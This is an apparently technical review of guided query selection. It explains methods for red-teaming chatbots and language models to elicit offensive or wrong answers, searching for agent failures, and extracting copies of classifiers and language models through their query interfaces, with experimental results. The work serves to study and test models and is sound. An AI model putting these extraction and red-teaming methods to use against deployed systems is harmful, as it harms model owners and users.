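Lee and colleagues ran the full loop in 2023 with a method called Bayesian red teaming. Most of their tests used BlenderBot-3B, a Facebook chatbot that was small even then. The method sends 50 random warm-up queries, fits a Gaussian process to the embeddings and scores, and ranks candidates by expected improvement with a diversity penalty. It then picks a batch of ten from the 200 best candidates, choosing ones that are dissimilar under the Gaussian process. A budget of 20,000 queries allows 1,995 rounds. To limit computing time, each fit uses at most 1,000 past answers, selected to spread widely over the embedding space.

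The penalty adjusts automatically during the search. λ rises by 1% when the wording of the failures overlaps more than a set limit, and falls when the overlap is well below that limit. Lee and colleagues set the limit just under the overlap among the failures found by random sampling, so the guided search couldn't beat random sampling by collecting more failures with more repetitive wording.

The table gives the share of 20,000 queries that produced an offensive exchange, according to an automated judge. "Most offensive first" runs the judge on the prompts alone and sends those with the highest scores, so the ranking needs no answers from the target.

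| Pool | Random | Guided | Most offensive first | Guided, with the prompt's offensiveness as an extra feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million questions written by the language model Bloom | 0.8% | 10.3% | 7.8% | 12.4% |
| 500,000 questions written by the language model OPT-66B | 4.2% | 11.4% | 41.5% | 52.5% |
| 116,000 lines from ConvAI2, a set of casual chats | 1.1% | 4.3% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 63,000 lines from Empathetic Dialogues | 2.8% | 7.0% | 6.5% | 7.2% |
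| 63,000 lines from Bot Adversarial Dialogue, where people provoke chatbots | 25.2% | 50.2% | 57.2% | 57.5% |

The guided search found failures at 2 to 13 times the rate of random sampling, a ratio called the lift. The lift was sometimes low partly because the pool was small relative to the number of queries. Empathetic Dialogues has about 1,760 failures at a base rate of 2.8%, so even a perfect search would find failures in only 8.8% of 20,000 queries. The guided search found about 1,400 of those failures, or four fifths. The lift cannot exceed the pool size divided by the number of queries, which is 3.15 here and 50 for the Bloom questions.

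Guided search has a less clear advantage over the offensiveness ranking. The ranking beat the plain guided search on three of the five pools, and on the OPT-66B questions it found more than three times as many failures. Adding the same offensiveness score to the surrogate's features made the guided search at least as good as the ranking on all five pools, but on ConvAI2 and Bot Adversarial Dialogue the difference was 0.3 points or less. On those two pools, a prober with a decent judge could have done about as well by sorting the list once instead of running 1,995 rounds of search.

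The judge in these tests scores the prompt together with the reply, so an offensive prompt may raise the score whatever the chatbot answers. Another of their experiments suggests that this matters. In it, GPT-3 continued a piece of text, and the judge scored only the continuation. Choosing the most toxic prompts first produced toxic continuations 24.0% of the time, compared with 34.1% for random choice and 50.6% for the guided search. A fixed ranking depends on a guess about what causes failures, while the guided search can use the target's answers to correct a bad guess.

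The guided search also raised the rate for two chatbots based on GPT-3.5, from 35.5% to 76.3% for one and from 10.7% to 40.4% for the other. The budget was 5,000 queries for each chatbot.

Another version of the method can edit prompts, so it isn't limited to those in the pool. One Gaussian process selects a prompt that a small change might make fail, and a second chooses replacements for up to three of its words. This raised the rate to 39.1% on the Bloom questions and to 41.3% on Empathetic Dialogues, well above what any selection from that pool could reach. These figures are hard to express as lift because the edited prompts come from a different distribution. The right baseline would be random edits to random prompts, which the comparison does not include.

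Fifty warm-up queries were enough on the Bloom questions, even though a base rate of 0.8% gives a 67% chance that none of the 50 failed. The surrogate learned from scores between −1 and 1, so it could still learn that a reply scoring −0.2 was closer to a failure than one scoring −0.9. When the only signal is pass or fail, the surrogate can't learn to make such distinctions from a warm-up run without failures.

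### Learning from weaker or earlier models

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind faced that problem in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), where they tested agents (programs that control a simulated body or car) for catastrophic failures. After 300,000 training attempts, their simulated humanoid fell about once in 110,000 attempts. A tester using random starting positions would need more than 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing even one fall. Training a classifier takes many failures, so the ordinary loop would have needed far more attempts than training the agent did.

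The testers instead trained the classifier on failures of earlier versions of the agent. Early in training the humanoid fell often, and the training run had already recorded each starting position and whether the humanoid fell. The classifier took two inputs: the starting position x and a description θ of the agent, such as how long it had trained. To test the final agent, they set θ to that agent's value and ranked new starting positions by predicted risk.

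A simple case shows why this can work. Suppose the true failure probability is a product,

f(x, θ) = g(x)h(θ),

where g says how hard a situation is and h how fragile the agent is. If an earlier agent fails 1,000 times as often as the final one, its records contain 1,000 times as many failures from which to learn g. The classifier may badly misjudge h for the final agent, since that agent has hardly ever failed. This doesn't affect the search, because h multiplies every prediction by the same number and leaves the ranking unchanged.

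If the testers knew f exactly, the best strategy would be to try the single riskiest situation over and over until the agent failed. With a learned approximation, the classifier may be wrong about that situation, and the testers would then repeat a harmless test forever. Uesato and colleagues instead drew a fresh random set of situations for each test and ran the one with the highest predicted risk. This is slightly less efficient, but it keeps the testers from spending the whole search on one bad prediction.

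They tested five agents in each setting. For the median humanoid agent, the method found a fall after about 33 attempts, compared with 110,000 for random testing. In simulated driving, it found a collision after about 5 attempts, compared with 1,000. The median speed-ups were 3,100 times for the humanoid and 198 times for driving. The advantage in hours was smaller because training the classifier took 70 minutes for the humanoid and 5 minutes for the car. With training time included, the method was 61 times faster than random testing for the humanoid and 27 times faster for driving.

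They also tried repeating the situations in which the agent had failed during training. This often helped with the humanoid, but one of the five agents had learned to handle all of those situations while still failing in others. A list of old failures can therefore become outdated. The classifier was less prone to this because it had learned what the difficult situations had in common.

An outside prober rarely has earlier versions of a commercial model but can often get results from other models. ProEval (Huang et al., April 2026) compared five language models on standard benchmarks and found groups of questions on which the models tended to succeed or fail together. If the same holds for a new target, the prober can use other models' results to identify related questions before querying the target. When other models have answered the same questions, the surrogate can take these relations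 directly from their scores. Otherwise it must rely on embeddings, which the prober can also tune on earlier results.

Their acquisition rule for finding failures considers only inputs whose upper confidence bound reaches the failure threshold, and picks the one with the largest uncertainty, σ(x). With β at zero, this is the most uncertain input among those with at least an even chance of failing. The rule gives up some immediate hits to explore inside the region where failures are likely.

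One test used Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 100 queries per run. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require unstated steps of reasoning, 48.0% of guided queries made the model fail, against 17.3% of random ones. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the rates were 30.0% and 7.0%. The guided rates were therefore 2.8 and 4.3 times the random ones. The first failure came after 3 or 4 guided queries on average, compared with 9.3 and 11.7 random ones. These results used an untuned, general-purpose embedding. Tuning it on earlier evaluations gave failure rates of 46.0% and 28.0%, so tuning brought no visible benefit for this purpose.

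Huang and colleagues also had a second model, Gemini 3 Pro, write new questions. They showed it questions from the pool that the surrogate had picked as likely failures and asked for a harder one. On mathematics, the target failed on 27.7% of the new questions, compared with 6.3% when the example questions were random. Gemini's instructions were the same in both cases, so the surrogate's choice of examples made the difference. On StrategyQA, the target failed on 40.3% of questions written from the surrogate's examples, 22.3% of those written from random examples and 30.3% of those written without examples. GPT-5 failed less often, but the gap remained. On mathematics, it failed on 20.5% of the guided questions and 3.2% of the unguided ones.

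With invented questions, the answer key can also be wrong. The researchers solved 80 of the questions themselves and found that Gemini 3 Pro had answered 90% correctly. The target also got seven of the other eight wrong, five of them with the same answer as Gemini. The researchers conclude that their failure rates are, if anything, too low, but eight questions are weak evidence for that.

### How the classifier can mislead

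The most common problem is a shortage of failures. Broadwater and Broadwater repeated their experiment with Qwen on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, using 5 replies per prompt at first and 25 in total. When Qwen was instructed to behave safely, only four prompts failed in the first five replies, so the classifier had almost nothing to learn from. The deeper run revealed two hidden failures, one of them in the top tenth. The resulting lift of 4.98 is the highest in the paper, but with only two hidden failures, the lift could only be 0, 4.98 or 9.97. Without the safety instruction, there were 21 hidden failures and the top tenth contained three, for a lift of 1.41. A prober with so few failures would do better to keep sampling at random, lower the threshold for what counts as a near miss, or use another model's results.

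Results from another model can also mislead. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like those of earlier agents. When Huang and colleagues estimated average performance, a badly matched source model could increase the error up to a hundredfold. To avoid this, they group models by the pattern of their scores on other benchmarks and use only those in the target's group. If that group has fewer than three models, the method gives no estimate.

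Features can leave out whatever causes the failures. With text statistics alone, XGBoost had a lift of 2.48 for Qwen but only 1.12 for Gemma on the same prompts. Features describing clusters of related prompts gave a lift of 2.30 for Qwen but 0.84 for Gemma, which is worse than random. Apparently, neither set of features recorded what distinguished Gemma's failures. Lee and colleagues' weak result on the OPT-66B questions has a similar explanation. Their surrogate used only the embedding, and adding one number, the prompt's own offensiveness, raised the rate from 11.4% to 52.5%. More queries would not necessarily have helped without that number, because a classifier can't separate two prompts whose features are the same.

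Even an accurate classifier can get stuck on one cluster. Each failure raises the predicted risk of its neighbours, so the prober sends those next. When they fail too, the classifier predicts even higher risk for that cluster. *ProbeLLM* (2026) distinguishes a failure case, which is one input with a wrong output, from a failure mode, which is a recurring pattern of failures with a common cause. It argues that a prober should count modes, whereas a hit rate counts cases. In tests by Huang and colleagues on the StrategyQA pool, the failures found by guided search covered slightly more topics than those found by random search, but were much more alike. On a measure of how widely the failures spread over the embedding, guided search scored 0.71 and random search scored 1.00. Penalising shared wording only partly helps, since two prompts can have no words in common and still fail for the same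 reason.

To force more variety, Huang and colleagues let a separate rule choose the topic of each new question. It scores topic s as

r + √(2 ln t / n),

where r is the share of questions on that topic that have produced a failure, n is the number of questions tried on it, and t is the total number so far. After 100 questions, a topic with three failures in ten tries scores 1.26, while one with no failures in two tries scores 2.15 and goes next. On StrategyQA this raised their overall diversity score only from 0.71 to 0.74 and cut the failure rate from 40.3% to 26.0%. On mathematics it cost nothing, with a failure rate of 31.3% against 27.7% and the same diversity.

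Judge errors are harder to notice because they look like successes. If a judge wrongly flags medical vocabulary as offensive, the classifier learns that medical prompts fail, the prober sends more of them, and the judge flags those too. The same can happen when a classifier provides the reward for training a query writer. Lee and colleagues checked for this by asking three crowd workers to rate each of 500 prompts from their editing method, along with the chatbot's replies. The judge had flagged 224 of these exchanges, but at least two of the three workers agreed on only 131 (58.5%), so the rest were false alarms by the workers' standard. Agreement was lower, at 38.2% and 28.1%, for two earlier methods that used a language model to write the prompts, so the guided search had not exploited the judge more than they had.

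A prober can watch for some of these problems by reserving a few places in every batch for random queries. The difference between their hit rate and that of the queries the classifier chose is a running measure of whether the classifier is helping. If a random query produces a hit in an area the classifier had rated as safe, the prober also learns where the classifier's features or training data fall short. Random queries do not expose a biased judge, because the same judge scores them. To detect that bias, someone has to read a sample of the flagged replies in each round before the classifier is retrained on them.

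## Choosing queries in order to copy a model

Guidance improves most on random sampling when the target is simple and returns only labels. Suppose a lender's model approves every applicant whose credit score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is above a hidden threshold. To copy the model, a prober only has to find that threshold.

### Halving the interval

Binary search begins with a query at 0.5. If the target approves, the threshold is lower and the next query is 0.25. If it rejects, the next query is 0.75. Every answer halves the interval that can contain the threshold, so n queries leave an interval of length 2⁻ⁿ. After ten queries, the length is about 0.001.

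With random queries, only the nearest point on each side of the threshold helps locate it. When n points fall uniformly between 0 and 1, those two points each lie about 1/(n + 1) from the threshold on average, so the interval between them is about 2/(n + 1). Narrowing it to 0.001 takes about 2,000 queries. A fixed list of evenly spaced points leaves gaps of 1/(n + 1), so it needs half as many, about 1,000. Using earlier answers to choose each query reduces the number to ten. No other method can beat that here, because n yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2ⁿ cases.

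Most classifiers use more than one number. A linear classifier with d features multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and returns the sign of the sum. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* points out that any active-learning algorithm that writes its own queries is also an attack, since an attacker can run it with the target supplying the labels. For linear classifiers it cites an algorithm that needs about

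2d·log(1/ε)

queries to find weights within a distance ε of the target's, when both sets of weights are scaled to length 1. With 50 features and natural logarithms, that is about 460 queries for ε = 0.01 and 690 for ε = 0.001. Ten times the precision costs 230 more queries. For random queries, the theoretical requirement grows roughly in proportion to d/ε, so ten times the precision costs about ten times as many. (The bound for random queries measures error as the share of inputs misclassified, not as a distance between weights, so only the growth rates are comparable.)

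In its own experiments, the same paper puts the cost of copying most linear classifiers at $0.09, or 900 queries to Amazon's prediction service at the listed price of $0.0001 each. The cost rises to $3.65 if the service randomly changes some of its answers.

This advantage depends on the target's scores being hidden. If the target returns exact probabilities, each answer gives a linear equation, and random points almost always give independent equations. With 50 features, a prober then needs only 51 random queries and no guidance.

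Classifiers with curved boundaries are harder to copy, such as kernel support vector machines, which judge an input by its similarity to certain training examples. An earlier attack on these models found a point on the boundary by running a binary search between two inputs with different labels, using a query at each step. The attack in the 2018 paper instead generates many random points, computes how far each lies from the boundary of the current copy, sends the nearest one to the target and retrains the copy. Since the copy runs on the attacker's computer, each round uses one query however many points are generated. This cut the number of queries by a factor of between 5 and 224. Both attacks are guided, though, so the comparison doesn't show the gain over random queries.

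### The unfinished copy as a surrogate

A deep network has no single threshold to search for, and its boundary can bend in ways that a few hundred queries can't reveal. The usual approach, as in the kernel attack, is to train a copy on the answers so far and use it as the surrogate, choosing the next queries from a pool based on its predictions.

Let p̂ₖ(x) be the probability that the unfinished copy gives to category k for input x. *Entropy sampling* picks the input with the largest value of

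H(x) = −Σₖ p̂ₖ(x) log p̂ₖ(x),

which is highest when the copy spreads its probability evenly over all categories. *Margin sampling* looks only at the two most likely categories and picks the input with the smallest value of

M(x) = p̂₍₁₎(x) − p̂₍₂₎(x),

where p̂₍₁₎ is the highest probability and p̂₍₂₎ the second highest.

With two categories, these rules always agree, but with more they can differ. Suppose the copy gives one image probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 for cat, dog and horse, and gives another 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. The first has an entropy of 0.74 and a margin of 0.01, and the second has an entropy of 1.09 and a margin of 0.10. Margin sampling sends the first image, because it lies almost on the boundary between cat and dog, while entropy sampling sends the second, because its probabilities are spread more evenly across the three categories.

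Both rules can fill a batch with near-duplicates, because similar images get similar scores. *K-centre selection* aims for coverage instead. If S is the set of inputs already queried or chosen, it adds the input x with the largest value of

min over s in S of ‖h(x) − h(s)‖,

where h turns an input into a list of numbers, such as the copy's output probabilities. This is the farthest-first rule that did worse than random sampling in the tests by Podhajski and colleagues, where it probably picked outliers. Attacks on image classifiers often apply it only after another rule has narrowed down the pool.

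Uncertainty sampling can also miss a mistake that the copy makes confidently, as in Dasgupta's four-cluster example. K-centre selection may find such mistakes, but only if h places the affected images far from those already queried.

### Two early attacks

ActiveThief, which Pal, Gupta and colleagues published in 2020, turned these rules into a general attack on deep classifiers. With the combination of rules that worked best on images, it runs as follows:

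1. Draw s inputs at random from a public pool, send them to the target and train a first copy on the answers.
2. Rank the remaining inputs by how small a change would flip the copy's prediction, using an algorithm called DeepFool. Inputs that need only a tiny change lie closest to the copy's boundary.
3. From the top of this ranking, choose k inputs by k-centre selection, so that the batch doesn't consist of near-duplicates.
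4. Send the batch, add the answers to the training data and retrain the copy from scratch.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the query budget runs out.

If a prober has a budget of q queries and starts with s random ones, each of the r later rounds sends a batch of k = (q − s)/r inputs. For example, a prober with 10,000 queries could start with 1,000 random ones and then send ten batches of 900.

*Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) collects results from ActiveThief and other attacks on classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. ActiveThief used photographs of other subjects as queries. When the target returned only labels, it reached a fidelity of 64.2% with 10,000 queries and 78.4% with 30,000. When the target returned probabilities, it reached 77.3% with 10,000. A query that returned probabilities was therefore worth roughly three that returned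 only labels, a larger effect than most gains from choosing queries well.

Knockoff Nets, by Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), learns which kinds of image to send. Its pool consists of photographs that already have category labels, such as those in ImageNet. An action is the choice of a category z, from which the attack then draws a random image. Each category has a preference H(z), and the attack chooses it with probability

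π(z) = e^H(z) / Σ e^H(z′),

where the sum runs over all categories z′. At the start the preferences are equal. After each answer, the attack computes a reward r and compares it with the average reward so far, r̄. It then updates the chosen category z and every other category z′:

H(z) ← H(z) + α(r − r̄)(1 − π(z))

H(z′) ← H(z′) − α(r − r̄)π(z′)

α sets the size of the step. With four equally likely categories and α = 1, a reward of 0.9 against an average of 0.5 raises the preference for the chosen category by 0.3 and lowers each of the others by 0.1. The chosen category's probability rises from 25% to 33%. This is a standard method for bandit problems, named after the example of a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them.

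The reward has three parts, which the attack puts on the same scale and adds up:

- **Certainty:** the gap between the target's highest and second-highest probabilities. A large gap suggests that the image resembles something in the target's training data.
- **Diversity:** Σₖ max(0, yₖ − ȳₖ), where yₖ is the target's probability for category k and ȳₖ is its recent average. This rewards images that produce answers unlike the recent ones.
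- **Loss:** how far the copy's prediction is from the target's answer, so that the attack returns to categories where the copy is still wrong.

The certainty reward and margin sampling use different models, so they aren't direct opposites. The certainty reward favours images that the target classifies easily, while margin sampling favours images that the copy can't classify. When the pool contains mostly irrelevant photographs, an image that the copy can't classify may have nothing to do with the target's task.

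Orekondy and colleagues tested the policy on classifiers for everyday objects, bird species, indoor scenes and signs of diabetic eye disease. The policy helped most with the first three when the pool included images from the targets' own datasets, because it could learn to choose those categories more often. With general photographs, the gains over random selection were smaller. For the eye scans, the policy was not consistently better than random selection and was sometimes worse, probably because no category of ordinary photographs resembles a retina.

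Both attacks are now mainly of historical interest, since they targeted classifiers with a fixed list of categories. But they established the methods that later experiments compared with random selection.

### Guided and random selection from the same pool

The experiments by Oliynyk and colleagues are particularly useful because they kept the pool, the target and the copy's design the same and changed only how they chose the queries. They trained three targets on CIFAR-10, all of which returned only labels. One was SimpleNet, a small network with 91.8% accuracy. The other two were versions of ResNet-34, a larger network. One version was trained from scratch (93.6%), and the other started from a network already trained on ImageNet (97.1%).

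The weakest attacker had no real photographs, so it used 45,000 images from the image generator Stable Diffusion. The prompts named the ten categories or things within them, such as particular kinds of bird. The researchers call this attack data-free, although the attacker knows the categories and the generator was trained on real images.

The study compared random selection with three alternatives. Active learning followed the ActiveThief loop, except that it shortlisted only twice as many images as each batch needed and searched one part of the pool per round. Adversarial augmentation picked images at random and sent each one twice, once unchanged and once with a small change designed to flip the copy's prediction. The third method made the same kind of change to images chosen by active learning.

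The table shows how much each method changed the copy's accuracy on real CIFAR-10 images, in percentage points compared with random selection. Each cell lists the results for SimpleNet, ResNet-34 trained from scratch and pretrained ResNet-34, in that order. The copy was always a pretrained ResNet-18.

| Queries | Active learning | Adversarial augmentation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.6, +2.2, +1.2 | −2.6, −0.4, −2.4 | −2.7, −0.4, −2.6 |
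| 5,000 | −0.5, +3.3, −2.1 | −3.0, +1.3, −3.1 | −2.5, +4.9, −2.6 |
| 10,000 | +3.6, +4.8, +4.9 | −3.6, +2.4, −0.2 | +0.8, +2.0, +4.1 |
| 20,000 | +1.3, +2.6, +4.5 | −1.3, 0.0, +3.0 | −1.9, +1.6, +5.4 |
| 45,000 | whole pool | −0.8, +0.9, +0.6 | +0.5, +0.3, +1.7 |

Active learning had mixed results up to 5,000 queries and helped against all three targets at 10,000. Oliynyk and colleagues suggest that with small budgets, the random start is too small for the copy to learn which images are valuable. For example, if a tenth of a 1,000-query budget goes on the random start, a copy trained on 100 images has to rank the other 44,900. At 45,000 queries, active learning can't improve on random selection because both send the whole pool.

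Adversarial augmentation did worse than random selection in 10 of the 15 settings, though in one of them by only 0.02 points. Half of the queries after the random start are slightly altered versions of other queries, so the budget covers fewer different images. DeepFool's changes are also very small, and the researchers suspect they were too small to affect the copy's boundary much.

Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the paper gives one score per setting and no spread over repeated runs. Against the pretrained target, the accuracy of random selection unexpectedly fell as the number of queries grew, from 72.0% with 5,000 queries to 70.5% with 10,000 and 69.0% with 20,000. Part of active learning's apparent gain at 20,000 queries therefore comes from a weak random result. Active learning's accuracy also fell, from 75.4% with 10,000 queries to 73.5% with 20,000.

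Still, 10,000 chosen images gave a more accurate copy than the whole pool of 45,000 for two of the three targets. For ResNet-34 trained from scratch, accuracy was 78.5% with the chosen images and 77.1% with the whole pool. If this difference is not chance, the extra generated images reduced accuracy somewhat, perhaps by teaching the copy more about how generated images look than about real ones.

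Fidelity changed in much the same way as accuracy in these tests, but the two measures diverge when the attacker has good data. One attack used 45,000 real CIFAR-10 images to copy the ResNet-34 that had been trained from scratch. The copy, also a ResNet-34, reached 96.7% accuracy, three points above its target, but only 93.5% fidelity. It matched 98.4% of the target's correct answers and 21.1% of its wrong ones, so most of the disagreement came from images the target got wrong.

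Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that a target's accuracy limits the fidelity of its copies, but this is better read as a strong tendency, because one of their own results slightly exceeds the limit. A ResNet-34 copy of SimpleNet had a fidelity of 92.0%, while SimpleNet's accuracy was 91.8%. The tendency still means that an attacker who wants a high-fidelity copy eventually has to find queries that expose the target's mistakes, and a copy that is already more accurate than its target offers no obvious way to predict where those mistakes are.

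### Better choices or a better pool

The same experiments show how much guidance matters compared with the source of the queries. The attacker with the best access used the target's own training images, and another used CINIC-10, a separate collection of photographs in the same ten categories. The table gives the fidelity of a ResNet-18 copy of the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, with 10,000 queries. For the two sets of real photographs, the last column gives the score Oliynyk and colleagues report for an attack with query optimisation, which appears to be the best score among the three guided methods.

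| Pool | Random selection | Guided selection |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images | 73.4% | 78.6% |
| CINIC-10 | 84.7% | 86.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.0% | 91.9% |

Active learning on generated images raised fidelity by about five points. Replacing the generated images with random CINIC-10 photographs raised it by 11 points, and using random images from the target's training data raised it by almost 18. With 1,000 random CIFAR-10 images, fidelity was 82.5%, compared with 77.3% for all 45,000 generated images.

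Guidance also helped less when the pool was better, adding about one point with either set of real photographs. A plausible reason is that many of the generated images were redundant. After only 1,000 queries, the copy was 94.6% accurate on new generated images but 66.1% accurate on real ones. If most images in a pool barely improve the copy, skipping them saves many queries, but a pool of varied photographs contains fewer such images.

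That gap also makes it hard for an attacker to tell whether guidance is working. An attacker with only generated images would think the copy was nearly finished. One with CINIC-10 would underestimate the copy, because CINIC-10's photographs are harder than the target's usual inputs. After 1,000 queries, the copy scored 64.3% on CINIC-10 and 71.3% on CIFAR-10. An attacker who compares methods only on their own pool of images could choose one that does worse on the target's usual inputs.

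Pretraining made an even larger difference at small budgets. With 1,000 random CIFAR-10 images, the pretrained ResNet-18 copy reached a fidelity of 82.5%, and a SimpleNet copy trained from scratch reached 51.0%. Since the two networks also differ in design, pretraining may not account for the whole gap. With 45,000 images, the gap narrowed to two percentage points.

These results support the objection by Shafran and colleagues that much of an attack's success comes from the data the attacker already has. Their example is a target model that divides a plane along a boundary whose middle section is straight and is the only part that matters to users. If the boundary is also straight outside that section, two queries anywhere on it are enough to recover it. If it bends there, an attacker who doesn't know which part matters has to learn the bends too. The minimum then rises to six queries for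 two bends and ten for four.

A guided attacker faces the same problem. Uncertainty sampling tends to pick queries wherever the copy's boundary is still unclear, including in regions that real inputs never reach. The attacker needs some knowledge of real inputs to avoid wasting queries there. That knowledge can come from a well-chosen pool or from a reward like the certainty score in Knockoff Nets.

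To test how far attacks rely on unfamiliar inputs, Shafran and colleagues modified their targets to return a consistent but false answer whenever confidence fell below a threshold. Attackers who supplemented a little real data with other images then did about as well as, or worse than, attackers who used the real data alone. The effect was weaker for the text classifier, where strings of real words and Wikipedia sentences resembled the real task closely enough to remain useful. Ordinary targets aren't built to give false answers, so the experiment shows where the attacks get their information but not how well they work in practice.

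An attacker who has real data may not need the target. Shafran and colleagues trained copies on random subsets of the CIFAR-10 training set, using either the target's probabilities, its labels or the correct labels from the dataset, and the results were nearly the same. The attacker could therefore have bought labels instead of querying the target. They estimate that labelling all 60,000 images by hand would cost about $2,400. An attack that needs 20 million queries costs less than that only if each query costs less than $0.00012, whereas an attacker with 3,000 suitable images could pay up to $0.80 per query.

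The target's probabilities did help attackers with little real data. For an attacker who had 1% of the training set and filled the rest of the budget with random pixels, the probabilities raised accuracy from 26.4% to 47.2%. For an attacker with 10%, accuracy rose from 81.3% to 82.6%.

The objection is weaker as a claim about guidance itself. The main experiments by Shafran and colleagues vary the source of the queries, but don't compare guided with random choices from the same pool. For that comparison, they cite active-learning research in which good methods improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 7% with a twentieth of the images labelled, and by up to 5% with a tenth labelled. Oliynyk and colleagues report even smaller gains for real photographs. So guidance can give a small gain once the attacker has chosen a source of queries, and a larger one if that source is poor.

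Counting only the images an attacker sends also leaves out what the copy learned beforehand. Shafran and colleagues' attacker used a tenth of the training set to train a CIFAR-10 copy to 79.2% accuracy. In the other study, a pretrained copy reached 82.3% with 1,000 images, a fiftieth of the training set. The setups differ, but pretraining probably explains much of the gap. An attacker without any of the target's data may still have a model pretrained on millions of similar photographs.

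### Language models

Targets are now more often language models that write free text, and the copy usually starts from a capable open model. Few attacks on these targets choose queries by the rules above. One reason is that a long reply has no single probability or margin to compare. Another is that a copy that already writes well can learn more from the content of the replies than from where a decision boundary lies.

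The attacks benchmarked in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mostly don't use guided selection. In the main comparison, the target was Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, and each copy started as Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The researchers assembled a pool of 100,000 prompts, 80% from logged conversations between users and chatbots and the rest from eleven public sets of questions. They shuffled the pool once. An attack with a budget of 1,000 queries uses the first 1,000 prompts, so in effect each attack gets the same random sample.

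Four of the six attacks use these prompts unchanged and differ only in how they train the copy. A fifth, Model Leeching, inserts them into templates. Only QEDKS, an attack designed to copy a model's knowledge of a particular field, uses the target's answers to produce further queries. For a budget of 1,000, it started with three seed questions, generated 498 queries from templates, and produced 499 more by asking follow-up questions about the answers. In the benchmark, QEDKS ran without its scheduling by perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts a text. This version adapts to the target's answers but doesn't appear to use a trained surrogate to rank its queries.

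The simplest comparison is with SeqKD, which takes prompts from the pool and trains the copy directly on the target's replies. Accuracy here is the average over six public tests of knowledge and reasoning. Similarity measures how closely the copy's replies match the target's on 3,000 other prompts. A typical pair of unrelated texts scores near 0, and identical texts score 1.

| | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
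|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, SeqKD | 60.7% | 61.1% | 60.5% |
| Accuracy, QEDKS | 59.9% | 59.1% | 57.7% |
| Similarity, SeqKD | 0.343 | 0.337 | 0.139 |
| Similarity, QEDKS | 0.350 | 0.349 | 0.350 |

At 1,000 queries, the adaptive attack's copy was two points less accurate, but its replies were very slightly closer to the target's. The accuracy result reversed with a second pair of models, where Qwen2.5 was the target and the copy started from a Qwen2.5 base model. QEDKS reached 63.3% accuracy and SeqKD 57.6%. QEDKS also scored higher on similarity, at 0.142 compared with −0.019.

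Neither result isolates the effect of the choice of queries, because Liu and colleagues kept each attack's own training settings. At 1,000 queries, SeqKD made one pass through its data in batches of 32, updating the copy about 31 times. QEDKS made two passes in batches of 16, updating the copy about 125 times, and used a learning rate ten times as high. The Qwen copy started as a base model that had not been trained to follow instructions, so it had more to gain from the heavier training regardless of the queries.

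The pool may also have favoured SeqKD in the accuracy tests, because nearly 9% of its prompts are training questions from five of the six test sets. The sixth is TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. In the Llama comparison, QEDKS did better than SeqKD on TruthfulQA, by 33.9% to 31.8%, but worse on the other five, with the largest gaps on two tests of common sense. A method that expands three seed questions would probably do best on a test of the field those questions came from.

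SeqKD's accuracy hardly changed when the number of queries rose from 100 to 10,000, so choosing 1,000 queries more carefully is unlikely to change it much either. When similarity fell at 10,000 queries, the share of repeated four-word sequences in the copy's replies rose from 12% to 46%, which points to a problem in training more than to a bad selection of prompts.

To test whether guidance helps in copying a language model, researchers would have to train two copies with the same settings and number of queries, one on queries drawn at random and the other on queries chosen by a surrogate from the same pool. They would also need tests on which the starting model does badly and the target does well, so that the copy has something to learn from the target. Specialised medical or legal questions might qualify.

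## Training a model to write the queries

A classifier that ranks an existing pool can't find failures that the pool doesn't contain. A prober who writes new queries avoids this limit but has far more candidates to choose from. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of ten tokens. No surrogate can rate them all, so the prober needs a generator that produces promising queries directly.

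The generator is usually a language model, here called the *writer*. It produces a query one token at a time and so gives every possible text a probability. Training on the target's answers makes queries like the ones that worked more probable. The writer's weights then take the place of the surrogate used in a pool search.

### The training loop

Most such training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from a numerical reward for what it tries. One round goes as follows:

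1. The writer receives a short instruction z, such as a request for a question, and samples a query x.
2. The target replies with y.
3. A reward model gives the reply a score R(y), for instance the probability that it is offensive.
4. The training program subtracts a penalty if the query has become much likelier than it was before training.
5. It adjusts the writer's weights so that queries with better results than usual become more likely and the others less likely.

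Over many rounds, the program tries to maximise

E[R(y)] − β·D_KL(π(·|z) ‖ π_ref(·|z)).

Here π is the writer in training, and π(x|z) is the probability that it writes x given z. The reference, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the original writer. E[R(y)] is the average reward over instructions, queries and replies. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of log(π(x|z)/π_ref(x|z)) over the queries that π samples, and β sets its weight.

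Suppose training has raised the probability of one query from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. The natural logarithm of that 100-fold increase is 4.6, so with β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.46, nearly half the maximum reward if rewards run from 0 to 1. The penalty keeps queries close to natural text because strings of nonsense are extremely unlikely under the original writer, so a writer that drifted towards them would incur a far larger penalty.

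The objective has an exact solution:

π*(x|z) = π_ref(x|z)·e^(R̄(x)/β) / Z,

where R̄(x) is the average reward for replies to x, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose 4% of the original writer's queries make the target fail, and a failure always earns 1 and a pass 0. With β = 0.5, 24% of the ideal writer's queries cause failures, and with β = 0.25, 69% do. Real training only approximates this solution.

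### From plain sampling to reinforcement learning

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) compared four ways of using a language model to write queries. The target was a DeepMind chatbot built on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher also wrote the questions, which were meant to open a conversation, and a smaller classifier judged whether the chatbot's replies were offensive.

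The first method, called zero-shot generation, prompted plain Gopher with a one-line instruction. It used no earlier answers, so it is the random baseline. Gopher wrote 500,000 questions, and 18,444 of them drew offensive replies.

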